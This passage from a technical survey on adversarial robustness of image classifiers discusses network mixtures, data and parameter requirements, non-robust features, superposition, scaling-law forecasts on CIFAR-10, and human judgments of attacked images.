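On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gained 7.86 points of natural accuracy and lost only 0.87 points of robust accuracy. At least on that dataset, then, a robust network can regain much of the natural accuracy it lacks with little loss of robustness. Some of the gain comes from extra data, because the ordinary networks were pretrained on much larger image collections. The mixtures also recovered only part of the shortfall in natural accuracy. MixedNUTS recovered about half of it on CIFAR-100 and just over a third on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

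None of the mixtures was more robust than the robust network it included, and the trade-off was sometimes worse. With smaller networks on CIFAR-10, adaptive smoothing raised natural accuracy from 84.92 to 91.51 percent but lowered robust accuracy from 53.09 to 42.78 percent.

Bai and colleagues also proved that if no two images with different labels can be altered into the same picture, some choice of α makes the mixture right whenever either network is right. But the rule in their proof selects the ordinary network exactly when that network is right, so using it requires the correct label, which is unknown at test time. Like the nearest-class rule of Yang and colleagues, it shows that a solution exists but not how to find one.

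The robust accuracies of MixedNUTS warrant some caution because using only the ordinary network's top class removes the gradient that attacks follow through that network. Bai and colleagues therefore attacked a smooth substitute. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was 42.97 percent when the attack followed the full logit transformation and 41.80 percent when it partly bypassed it. The best known robust accuracy that RobustBench lists for the CIFAR-10 mixture, 69.71 percent, also comes from the developers' own attack. A much lower figure would be surprising, because the ordinary network can change the robust network's prediction only where the robust network's top class leads by a small margin.

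### Does more training data remove the cost?

More data has considerably raised the natural accuracy of robust networks. Wu and colleagues' best vision transformer, trained largely on generated images, has 95.76 percent natural accuracy on CIFAR-10. It beats the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench and is 3.74 points below the best ordinary classifier. On ImageNet, AdvXL's largest network, which also trained on web images, is 7.1 points below the best ordinary model in natural accuracy.

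Natural and robust accuracy have also risen together. The current CIFAR-10 leader on RobustBench is 29.7 points more robust than the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues, and its natural accuracy is 6.5 points higher. Greater robustness therefore does not always come at the expense of natural accuracy. A fixed training method can still trade one for the other, as varying the weight β in TRADES shows.

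These figures do not show that adversarial training no longer reduces natural accuracy, because ordinary networks also benefit from more data. Wu and colleagues did not train an ordinary transformer on the same generated images, so we can't tell how much adversarial training reduced natural accuracy. An ordinary transformer might have scored well above 95.76 percent.

Tsipras and colleagues trained robust and ordinary networks on training sets of different sizes. With few images, adversarial training sometimes improved natural accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, because the attacked images acted as additional training examples. As the training sets grew, the robust networks fell behind the ordinary ones. The largest CIFAR-10 set they used was the standard one of 50,000 images, while Wu and colleagues had 50 million generated images available, so the result may not hold at that scale.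 But it shows that a robust network can gain from more data while falling further behind an ordinary one.

### The larger loss under attack

The CIFAR-10 leader's natural accuracy is 5.8 points below the best ordinary classifier's, and its robust accuracy is 20.0 points below its own natural accuracy. These two gaps are separate, because a model could match the best ordinary classifier on unaltered images and still fail on many of them under attack.

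A rough calculation shows how much robust accuracy could rise if natural accuracy fully recovered. The leader's robust accuracy is 78.7 percent of its natural accuracy, so about 79 of every 100 images it labels correctly stay correct under attack. The last column assumes that this share stays the same while natural accuracy rises to that of the best ordinary model. All values are percentages.

| Benchmark | Network | Natural | Robust | Correct images that survive attack | Robust, with best ordinary natural accuracy |
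|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 78.7 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | ViT-L/2 | 95.76 | 74.97 | 78.3 | 77.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | ViT-L/2 | 82.45 | 44.07 | 53.5 | 51.4 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | AdvXL, ViT-g/14 | 83.9 | 71.0 | 84.6 | 77.0 |

All four networks would still be below 80 percent. The estimates are probably too high, because the images a robust network mislabels without an attack are likely to be among the hardest to defend.

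## What makes robust classification harder to learn?

Networks trained to resist attack are far more robust on their training images than on new ones, so much of the difficulty is in generalisation. The best-supported explanation is that robust classification needs more training images than ordinary classification. Researchers have also argued that robust classification needs larger networks, that images contain predictive but fragile patterns people do not see, and that networks store more features than they can keep separate.

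### The need for more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that the number of examples needed for robustness can grow with the number of input values, even when ordinary accuracy needs only one example. In their artificial task, each input has d values and belongs to one of two classes. Each value is random noise plus a fixed number, which is θᵢ in one class and −θᵢ in the other. The θᵢ have a typical size of 1, the noise has a standard deviation proportional to d^(1/4), and the learner has to estimate the θᵢ from labelled examples.

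A single example is enough for 99 percent natural accuracy, however large d is. For high robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the learner needs roughly

n ≈ ε² · √d

examples, apart from constant and logarithmic factors.

Suppose d is 10,000, every θᵢ is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The learner multiplies its one example by that example's label, +1 or −1, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight equals θᵢ plus an error of about 5. These large errors mostly cancel out when the classifier computes its score. On new examples of the positive class, the score averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so its sign is almost always right.

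An attacker who can change each input value by up to 0.5 can prevent the errors in the weights from cancelling by moving each value against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights, or about 20,300, and the classifier gets almost every example wrong. Averaging 25 training examples reduces the error in each weight from 5 to 1. The attack then lowers the score by only about 5,800, and the classifier gets almost every example right.

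No algorithm can avoid the need for more examples. With too few, the learner's best estimate of θ is so close to zero that the attacker can subtract it from one class and add it to the other. The learner then can't distinguish the two classes, and its robust accuracy is near 50 percent. The original result covers ℓ∞ attacks, and *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) notes that later work extended it to other norms.

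The square root of d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 443 for ImageNet images of 256 × 256 pixels. We cannot calculate from these figures how many more photographs a robust classifier needs, because the formula leaves out constants and photographs are not noisy copies of two fixed patterns.

The result also depends heavily on the data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second task in which every value is +1 or −1. A classifier can undo any change smaller than 1 by rounding each value to the nearer of the two, so one example is enough for robust accuracy as well. A similar rounding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Some other shortcut that nobody has found might work for photographs.

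Experiments on real images match the general prediction. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers. Natural accuracy levelled off at a much smaller training set size than robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network correctly classified almost the whole training set under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was about 50 points lower, at 47 percent.

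### Robust overfitting

Longer training can widen this gap. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. On CIFAR-10, the peak came shortly after they first lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. The table gives test accuracies in percent under PGD, at the peak and at the end of training.

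| Dataset and budget | Robust, peak | Robust, end | Natural, at robust peak | Natural, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 88.7 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 63.0 | 49.5 |

On every dataset except ImageNet, natural accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell, so someone who watched only natural accuracy would have missed the decline. The ImageNet figures are less certain because accuracy varied widely from one epoch to the next.

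The simplest remedy is to stop training when robust accuracy peaks. With early stopping, plain adversarial training reached 57.7 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly more than the 56.6 percent originally reported for TRADES with the same architecture and attack. Much of the apparent advantage of newer methods had come from early stopping.

Rice and colleagues then tried the usual remedies for overfitting on a smaller network, whose robust accuracy peaked at 53.3 percent. Penalising large weights, blanking out part of each image and blending pairs of images did not improve much on early stopping. Extra data did help: adding 500,000 photographs labelled by another classifier raised the peak to 59.8 percent.

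That result strongly supports the need for more data. But overfitting can have causes other than too few images, such as wrong labels that the network memorises.

### The need for more parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a small model cannot fit noisy data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in the model's output per unit of ℓ2 change in the input. If L is small, a small change to an image cannot move the output far. For a model with p parameters and n training examples of d values each, the law is

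L ≥ about √( n · d / p )

It applies when the model fits the training labels so closely that it must have memorised some of their noise.

With p = n, roughly the minimum for fitting n labels at all, L is at least about √d. Bringing L down to about 1 takes p = n · d parameters. For the CIFAR-10 training set, that is

50,000 × 3,072 ≈ 154 million

The argument is easiest to follow with random labels of +1 and −1. In many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere, a property called isoperimetry. Such a function is unlikely to be +1 on half of the examples and −1 on the other half. The probability that a given function fits all n labels is at most about e^(−n·d/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about n · d / L², which can be rearranged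 to give the law.

Some current robust networks have fewer than 154 million parameters and others have more, but passing that number does not seem to matter much. The WideResNet-82-8 is well below it, yet is more robust than the older and much larger WideResNet-70-16, which exceeds it by a wide margin.

But 3,072 may be the wrong dimension to use. Neighbouring pixels are closely related, and most combinations of pixel values look like static, so photographs fill only a small part of the space. Their effective dimension is the number of independent ways they vary. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of just over 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. If CIFAR-10 also had an effective dimension of 40, the law would require only 2 million parameters, fewer than any competitive network has. But these estimates may not be the right ones for the law, because examples packed into a smaller region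 behave as if their dimension were higher.

The uncertainty is just as large on ImageNet. Bubeck and Sellke speculated that a good robust classifier would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. They assumed 14 million images, over ten times as many as the benchmark's training set, and an effective dimension about a hundredth of the number of pixel values. With an effective dimension of 40, the same calculation gives 560 million parameters. AdvXL reached 71.0 percent robust accuracy with about a billion parameters, which is more than 560 million but well below Bubeck and Sellke's range.

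They found that the law agrees better with experiments on MNIST. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy rose from about 10 to 90 percent at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95 percent at about 3 million. The law predicts 1 to 10 million parameters if the effective dimension is between about 15 and 150. This is closer to the experimental results than the tens of thousands suggested by the classical rule of one parameter per example, but the predicted range is so wide that the comparison is a weak test of the law.

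The law limits ℓ2 smoothness on the training data, whereas the benchmarks usually measure accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks on test images. A large enough network can still be fragile, and the law does not apply to a small one that doesn't memorise the noise. Bubeck and Sellke suggest early stopping as a way to prevent this memorisation, citing experiments by Rice and colleagues. The theorem also assumes that the weights are not extremely large. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses the two-layer case without this assumption, a question Bubeck and Sellke had left open.

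The direct evidence that larger networks help is stronger than the case for any particular size. Rice and colleagues found that wider networks had higher peak robust accuracy, although robust overfitting occurred at every width.

### Predictive patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary networks are fragile because they learn real patterns in the data that an attacker can exploit. They call a feature useful if it is correlated with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if it stays correlated after the worst allowed change to the image, and non-robust if an attacker can remove or reverse the correlation. Ordinary training rewards both kinds because it does not account for attacks.

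They tested this by training a network on images with apparently wrong labels.

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Alter the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat. A person still sees a dog.
3. Label the altered image "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

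They chose the new classes in two ways. With random targets, what a person sees in the image has almost no relation to the new label. With fixed targets, every dog might be relabeled "cat" and every cat "deer", so the visible object consistently indicates the wrong class. A network that learned only from the visible objects would call every dog in the test set a cat, and its accuracy would be close to zero. The table gives the actual test accuracies in percent. Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones.

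| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The small alterations must therefore have contained information about real cats. This also explains why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, since networks trained on similar images would learn similar patterns.

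Several researchers questioned this interpretation. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found that the alterations also contained faint traces of robust features, which could account for at least 23.5 points of the roughly 88 percent accuracy with random targets. This objection is weaker for fixed targets, where the original image's robust features point to the wrong answer.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unaltered. Wallace briefly trained a CIFAR-10 network, kept only the 18,768 training images it misclassified, and labeled them with its wrong predictions. A new network trained only on these images reached 49.7 percent test accuracy, so the wrong labels had passed on some of what the first network had learned. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this could happen only if the first network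 had learned useful features, as they had argued.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) shows that some adversarial examples contain no non-robust features. Nakkiran's attack pushes one network towards the wrong class while keeping ten others on the correct one. At ℓ∞ 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it fooled the intended network 98.6 percent of the time but transferred to a new network only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both attacks. A new network trained on the PGD images reached 23.7 percent test accuracy, compared with 2.5 percent for one trained on images from Nakkiran's attack. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have more than one cause.

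Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether non-robust features are useful outside ordinary classification. They used images rebuilt to contain only the features that an ordinary network relies on. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a classifier trained on these images kept 64.5 percent of the accuracy it had with natural images. A simple classifier using features from a diffusion model trained on the rebuilt images kept only 14.1 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for a particular type of training. Classifiers that learn these shortcuts are still fragile, even if the features are of little use for other tasks.

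Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images from the features of a robust network, and ordinary training on them gave a fairly robust classifier. Li and colleagues re-tested this result using AutoAttack with ℓ∞-bounded perturbations and found little robustness. Removing fragile patterns from the training set is therefore not an established substitute for adversarial training.

The relabelling experiment does more to explain why ordinary training fails than why robust accuracy stays below 80 percent. Adversarial training already discourages networks from using patterns that an attacker can reverse. Avoiding those patterns may reduce natural accuracy somewhat, but it does not explain why a network resists attacks on its training images and fails on new ones.

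### Too many features in too few dimensions

A layer of a network represents an image as a list of numbers, and researchers often treat each feature as a direction in the space of those lists. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 mutually perpendicular directions. It can still represent 100 features if few of them are active at once, but their directions must then overlap. This is called superposition. Reading feature j from the layer gives

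reading = aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ · (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where aᵢ is the activity of feature i and vᵢ its direction. The sum is interference from the other features. Suppose a feature overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each. If two of those are active at strength 1, they add 0.2 to the reading. An attacker who raises all 50 by only 0.2 adds 1.0, enough to make an absent feature look present.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks became more vulnerable to adversarial attacks as they packed in more features per dimension, but was hesitant to apply this to real networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the link in both directions on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them.

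One test compared 30 trained networks that differed in how often each feature was present, from always to 10 percent of the time. Rarer features led to denser packing. They also led to greater vulnerability, except when the network arranged its features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. In the reverse test, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. Average interference was about twice as high in ordinary networks as in robust ones.

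This is fairly good evidence that superposition can cause vulnerability in such networks. Changing how often features appear also changes the data, but the same relationship held in the adversarially trained networks, where the data stayed the same. The amount of superposition explains only part of the vulnerability, however, because those networks were often more robust than it alone would predict.

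The evidence for image classifiers is weaker because nobody can directly count the features in a ResNet-18 or control how it packs them. Gorton and Lewis instead trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of learned features. The autoencoders rebuilt activity more accurately for classifiers trained against larger attacks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. Images altered by PGD also activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features in the last stage as unaltered images did.

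These results show that adversarial training changes image classifiers in the way the theory predicts, but not that reducing superposition would make a classifier robust. Adversarial training could make activity easier to reconstruct for another reason, and Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot measure how much superposition contributes in real networks.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a controlled test on images. It forced vision transformers to pass their final features through a narrow layer, with as few as 20 dimensions for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Successful attacks had the structure predicted from the overlap between classes. In simpler artificial networks, real attacks closely matched the theoretical optimum, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97.

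They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network has only ten classes and usually hundreds of dimensions in its last layer, so it has enough room to represent the classes without overlap. Features in earlier layers could still interfere with each other, as could those in the last layer if training compresses them into fewer dimensions than are available.

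### What explains the gains from generated images?

If robust classification is harder to learn because data is scarce, the most direct prediction is that adding generated images will help and will reduce robust overfitting. Both happened on CIFAR-10, although the diffusion model that generated the images was trained only on the original training photographs. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to every algorithm, including one that trains a diffusion model and then uses its images, so generating more images could not have helped if the photographs had contained too little information. The gain therefore suggests that the photographs already contained enough information for higher robust accuracy, but that plain adversarial training could not extract it.

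The law of Bubeck and Sellke does not predict this gain. For a network of fixed size, more images make smooth fitting harder, and 50 million of them would raise n · d to about 154 billion. The results do not contradict the law, because networks that see each generated image only once or twice probably do not memorise it. A small network gained little when the generated images increased from 1 million to 50 million, which is consistent with the need for capacity, although short training also limited that gain.

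Non-robust features and superposition are compatible with the robustness gain from generated images, but do not predict it by themselves. Huang and colleagues found that generated images made an ImageNet classifier more robust and its activity easier for a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct, as expected under the superposition account. In a CIFAR-10 network, keeping 99 percent of natural accuracy took 14 dimensions without generated images and 11 with them. Such lower-dimensional activity might be easier to reconstruct even if superposition had not changed.

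Huang and colleagues suggest that generated images may help partly because they are easier to classify than real ones, and that image quality may not be the main factor. Quality does have some effect, since better images gave higher robust accuracy in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Ease of classification and image quality could both matter if a good generator produces clear, typical examples of each class.

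The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) conclude that robust training requires both many examples and many parameters. Davis (2024) recounts in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed something similar in 2018, namely that classifying every small variation of an image correctly would take a larger network than classifying most of them, and therefore more data.

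A second experiment by Nakkiran shows how the two can interact. The task is to tell black images from white ones. The images have slight pixel noise, and 10 percent of the 10,000 training images have wrong labels. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 that had fitted 99.9 percent of the training labels failed on almost every test image after changes of 0.01 per pixel. Stopping training after one epoch gave a robust classifier. The fully trained network became fragile because it bent its decision boundary around the wrong labels, which is the kind of fitting that Bubeck and Sellke's law describes.

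Superposition would also help explain why robustness takes more capacity, because a network that has to keep its features further apart needs more dimensions to store the same number. It can be combined with the account of Ilyas and colleagues, since the features that interfere with one another may each be useful. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the fragility to patterns in the images, whereas under superposition it comes from how the network stores those patterns. Reducing superposition in an image classifier without changing its training data would help to separate the two explanations, but Gorton and Lewis know of no method for doing this.

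## How far could more data and compute raise the figure?

Formulas that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10 training runs suggest that robust accuracy at 8/255 could reach about 80 percent, but only with thousands of times the computation of the best current run or with much better generated training images. The team used these formulas to design the leading network on RobustBench. The formulas also predict a plateau near 90 percent, which the team attributes to attacked images that people also misclassify.

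### The fitted formula

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. The images came from seven generators with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65, where lower is better. A network saw nearly every image only once, so each extra image was new to it. After training, they attacked the test images with 40 steps of PGD and measured the TRADES loss. Their main formula for this loss is

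L = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. (The exponent β is unrelated to the TRADES weight of the same name.) The fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. The other two values depend on image quality:

E′ = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

B′ = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28

Worse images raise E′, the loss that scaling cannot remove. They also lower B′, because adding more of them helps less. The table applies the formula to the leading network, using the FID of the best generator.

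| Term | Source of the loss | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A / N^α | The network is too small | 0.059 |
| B′ / D^β | There are too few images | 0.075 |
| E′ | Remains at any size | 0.561 |
| L | Total | 0.695 |

To convert loss into accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

The formula predicts 73.7 percent accuracy for the leading network under PGD. The network scored 73.71 percent under AutoAttack, which usually gives a figure about a point lower than this PGD attack, so it did about a point better than predicted.

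Doubling either N or D cuts the corresponding term by about 15 percent. Doubling both takes four times the computation and would add only about 1.5 points, because E′ accounts for most of the loss.

### The forecast

The formula predicts that accuracy would level off at 89.8 percent, with a loss of 0.48, given perfect images (FID 0) and unlimited scale. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90 percent, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations. This is 700 million times the computation used for the leading network, and would take 25,000 of the AI chips current in 2024 about 3,000 years. The exact number of operations means little because the curve is almost flat there, and the formula gives 88.7 percent at 10³⁰ operations.

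Reaching 80 percent would take far less. The next table takes their predicted losses at 10²⁵ operations, about 7,000 times as many as were used to train the leading network, and converts them to accuracy with the same line. PFGM++, with an FID of 1.76, is one of their three best generators. Besides the main formula, they fitted a plain power law to the best runs at each level of compute, and a formula in which poor image quality limits the benefit of more data.

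| Fit | Images | Accuracy at 10²⁵ operations (%) | Accuracy at unlimited scale (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | PFGM++ | 88.3 | No plateau |
| Main formula | PFGM++ | 80.0 | 83.8 |
| Quality-limit formula | PFGM++ | 78.5 | At most 84.5 |
| Main formula | Perfect | 86.0 | 89.8 |
| Quality-limit formula | Perfect | 83.8 | 86.8 |

These are PGD accuracies, and AutoAttack would give about a point less. With PFGM++ images, the two formulas that include a plateau therefore give slightly less than 80 percent at 10²⁵ operations. The power law gives a higher accuracy, but it is unreliable so far beyond the data because it assumes that the loss can keep falling towards zero.

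The cluster of 25,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in about eleven days at full speed, so a large company could afford the attempt. But it would need a network of about 19 billion parameters and some 70 billion different images, according to the main formula. The largest set from any one generator in the study had 100 million images. A generator trained on only 50,000 photographs may not be able to produce that many usefully different images.

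Better generated images could save most of this computation. With perfect images, the main formula predicts 80 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at about ten times the leading network's computation. However, a low FID does not guarantee useful images. A generator that copied its training photographs would have a nearly perfect FID but give the classifier nothing new to learn from.

The plateau is the least certain part of the forecast. The largest run used for the fit had 316 million parameters and 100 million images. The formula gives about 71 percent for a run of that size, so the plateau is an extrapolation of almost 19 points. The linear conversion from loss to accuracy also fails at low loss, because it gives more than 100 percent accuracy for any loss below 0.34.

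### Tests of the forecast

The main formula accurately predicted the losses of networks trained on images from two generators not used in the fit. Bartoldson and colleagues used their fits to choose the WideResNet-82-8, which beat the much larger WideResNet-70-16 by 0.9 points with the same training compute. The main formula predicts a lead of about 0.7 points.

This is good evidence for their advice on dividing computation between network size and data. The two should grow at about the same rate with high-quality images, but most extra computation should go into a larger network with the worst images. The tested networks were close to those in the fit, however, so the test provides little evidence about a plateau many points higher.

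The formulas also describe only WideResNets. For a WideResNet with as many parameters as the ViT-L/2 of Wu and colleagues and the same number of training images, the main formula predicts 73.1 percent accuracy under PGD. The ViT-L/2 scored 74.97 percent under the stronger AutoAttack, although it saw the same 50 million images about ten times each. A model with a different architecture and training settings can therefore exceed the formula's prediction.

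The transformer does not clearly improve faster with more training than the formula predicts, though. Processing five times as many images raised the ViT-L/2's accuracy by 2.8 points, compared with a predicted 2.5. Processing three times as many raised the smaller ViT-B/2's accuracy by 1.2 points, compared with a predicted 1.8.

Changes to the training loss can also replace some computation. The alignment term of Huang and colleagues added 0.7 points to a ViT-B/2 with about 4 percent more training time. According to the formula, the same gain near the leading network would take almost twice the computation.

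The forecast may be too pessimistic for ImageNet, where real photographs are plentiful. AdvXL used about twelve times as much computation as the previous best ImageNet model and is more than 11 points ahead of the listed leaders. On CIFAR-10, the main formula predicts a gain of only about 2.5 points from a twelvefold increase in computation.

### Other scaling studies

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, gave a similar warning after training 320 CIFAR-10 networks. They divided the runs into 19 levels of computation, took the best AutoAttack accuracy at each level, and fitted

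accuracy = 50.86 · C^0.01

where C is the amount of computation. With such a small exponent, ten times the computation raises an accuracy of 60 percent to only 61.4 percent. Their best network scored 60.14 percent, and reaching 80 percent from there would take about 2.5 trillion times the computation.

Later results show that this estimate is far too pessimistic. The leading network used roughly 30 times the computation of a WideResNet-70-16 in the study by Debenedetti and colleagues. Their formula predicts about 62 percent for such an increase, but the network reached 73.71 percent, probably mainly because it had more and better data. Debenedetti and colleagues used at most 1 million generated images, while the leading network had 300 million from better generators. Their formula therefore mostly measures the benefit of computation when the supply of images hardly grows. They also found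 that accuracy rose faster with computation in runs that used generated images.

Another weakness of their fit is that it has no plateau, so it would eventually predict accuracy above 100 percent. They also could not reproduce an important earlier result, getting 59.92 percent with a recipe whose developers had reported 63.58 percent.

More recent work on scaling gives only indirect evidence about white-box accuracy. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their attacks included coloured masks, image corruptions and artistic versions of objects. A tenfold increase in data was associated with an attack success rate 3.2 points lower, and a tenfold increase in model size with a rate 13.4 points lower. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so the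 figures do not cleanly separate the two effects.

None of the attacks used the models' weights or followed a norm budget, but the results are consistent with the CIFAR-10 study's finding that data quality matters as well as quantity. DINOv2, a model trained on carefully selected images, did slightly better than SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many.

Developers can also put extra computation into running a model instead of training it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that this can greatly improve robustness if training has prepared the model to benefit from it. Most of its experiments used small models that process both images and text, so it offers little guidance on how far CIFAR-10 classifiers could improve.

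### Attacked images that people misread

To investigate the plateau, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members labelled each attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4 labelled only the attacked images.

On average, the three people labelled about 64 percent of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 labelled 44 percent correctly. If the people were also right about the 7,371 images the network classified correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46 percent.

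Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. In 39 percent of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network. Some of these images had gained visible features of a bird, deer or dog. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

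Removing the invalid images leaves 9,273, and the network classifies 7,371 of them correctly. As before, the human figures in the table assume that people correctly classify every image that the network does.

| Test set | Images | Network accuracy (%) | Estimated human accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 10,000 | 73.71 | 90.46 |
| Without invalid images | 9,273 | 79.49 | 96.46 |

The network is still below 80 percent after this correction. Another 60 invalid images would have put it above 80, and a slightly stricter rule for validity might have found them. But the raters could still recognise 1,902 of the images it failed on, or 72 percent.

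### How reliable is the human estimate?

Some of the images were hard to recognise before the attack. The three people misread about 954 of the attacked images on average, and Bartoldson and colleagues report that their accuracy was 25 percent lower on attacked images than on unaltered ones. They therefore misread about 300 of the unaltered images if this means 25 percentage points, or about 400 if it means a quarter of their original accuracy. Roughly a third of the 9.5-point human shortfall was thus present before the attack, which accounts for only about 6 points.

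This average may understate the effect on the images that were actually altered. The network misclassified 632 of the 2,629 images without any attack, and AutoAttack normally leaves such images unchanged. If the study followed this practice, the original and attacked versions of those 632 images were identical, and raters' accuracy on the other 1,997 fell by about a third instead of a quarter.

The raters were also few and knew the purpose of the study. They had no extensive training in the task, which may partly explain their mistakes on tiny, blurred photographs. A larger group of independent raters could find more or fewer invalid images.

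Even an exact count would not measure human robustness, because AutoAttack optimised the images to fool the network. An attack designed to fool people would probably reduce human accuracy further. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The close match between the 89.8 percent plateau and the 90.46 percent human estimate is also weak evidence that the two have the same cause, because the human estimate depends on which network the attack targeted and the quality-limit formula gives a plateau about three points lower.

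### Independent evidence that small changes mislead people

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found stronger effects with larger changes. They used PGD to alter 224 × 224-pixel photographs, guided by either an ordinary ResNet-50 or adversarially trained versions of it. Online raters saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories. The study recruited 119 people in total.

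With changes guided by a robust network at an ℓ2 budget of 30, people chose a category other than the original about 90 percent of the time. When the attack aimed for a particular category, people chose it about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent by chance. Changes of the same size guided by the ordinary network had little effect. Results differed little across viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing does not explain them.

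Gaziv and colleagues used a larger budget than the standard benchmarks do. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in each image, it allows a change of about 20 levels per value. Changing every value by 8 levels, the most that 8/255 allows, gives an ℓ2 length of only 12.2. Changes made with the best robust network did begin to steer people at smaller budgets, with about 10 percent choosing the target category at a length of 9. The results therefore support the claim that allowed changes can alter what people see, but the 90 percent figure does not apply at 8/255.

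They also help explain why invalid images appear when the attacked network is robust. Many changes that are meaningless to people don't alter such a network's predictions, so the attack has to add features that look more like another class. As networks improve, invalid images could therefore make up a growing share of the remaining failures.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that, at 8/255, successful attacks on the defence from *Ensemble everything everywhere* also "not infrequently" changed what people saw in the image. The observation is informal, so it adds little to the estimate of how often the problem occurs.

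In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) take the opposing view that changes that fool networks do not fool people. They altered random noise until a network was more than 90 percent confident that it showed a particular class, then estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. By their measure, photographs of one CIFAR-10 class vary in about 10 directions. Images made this way for an ordinary network varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, and those made for the most robust networks varied in about 250.

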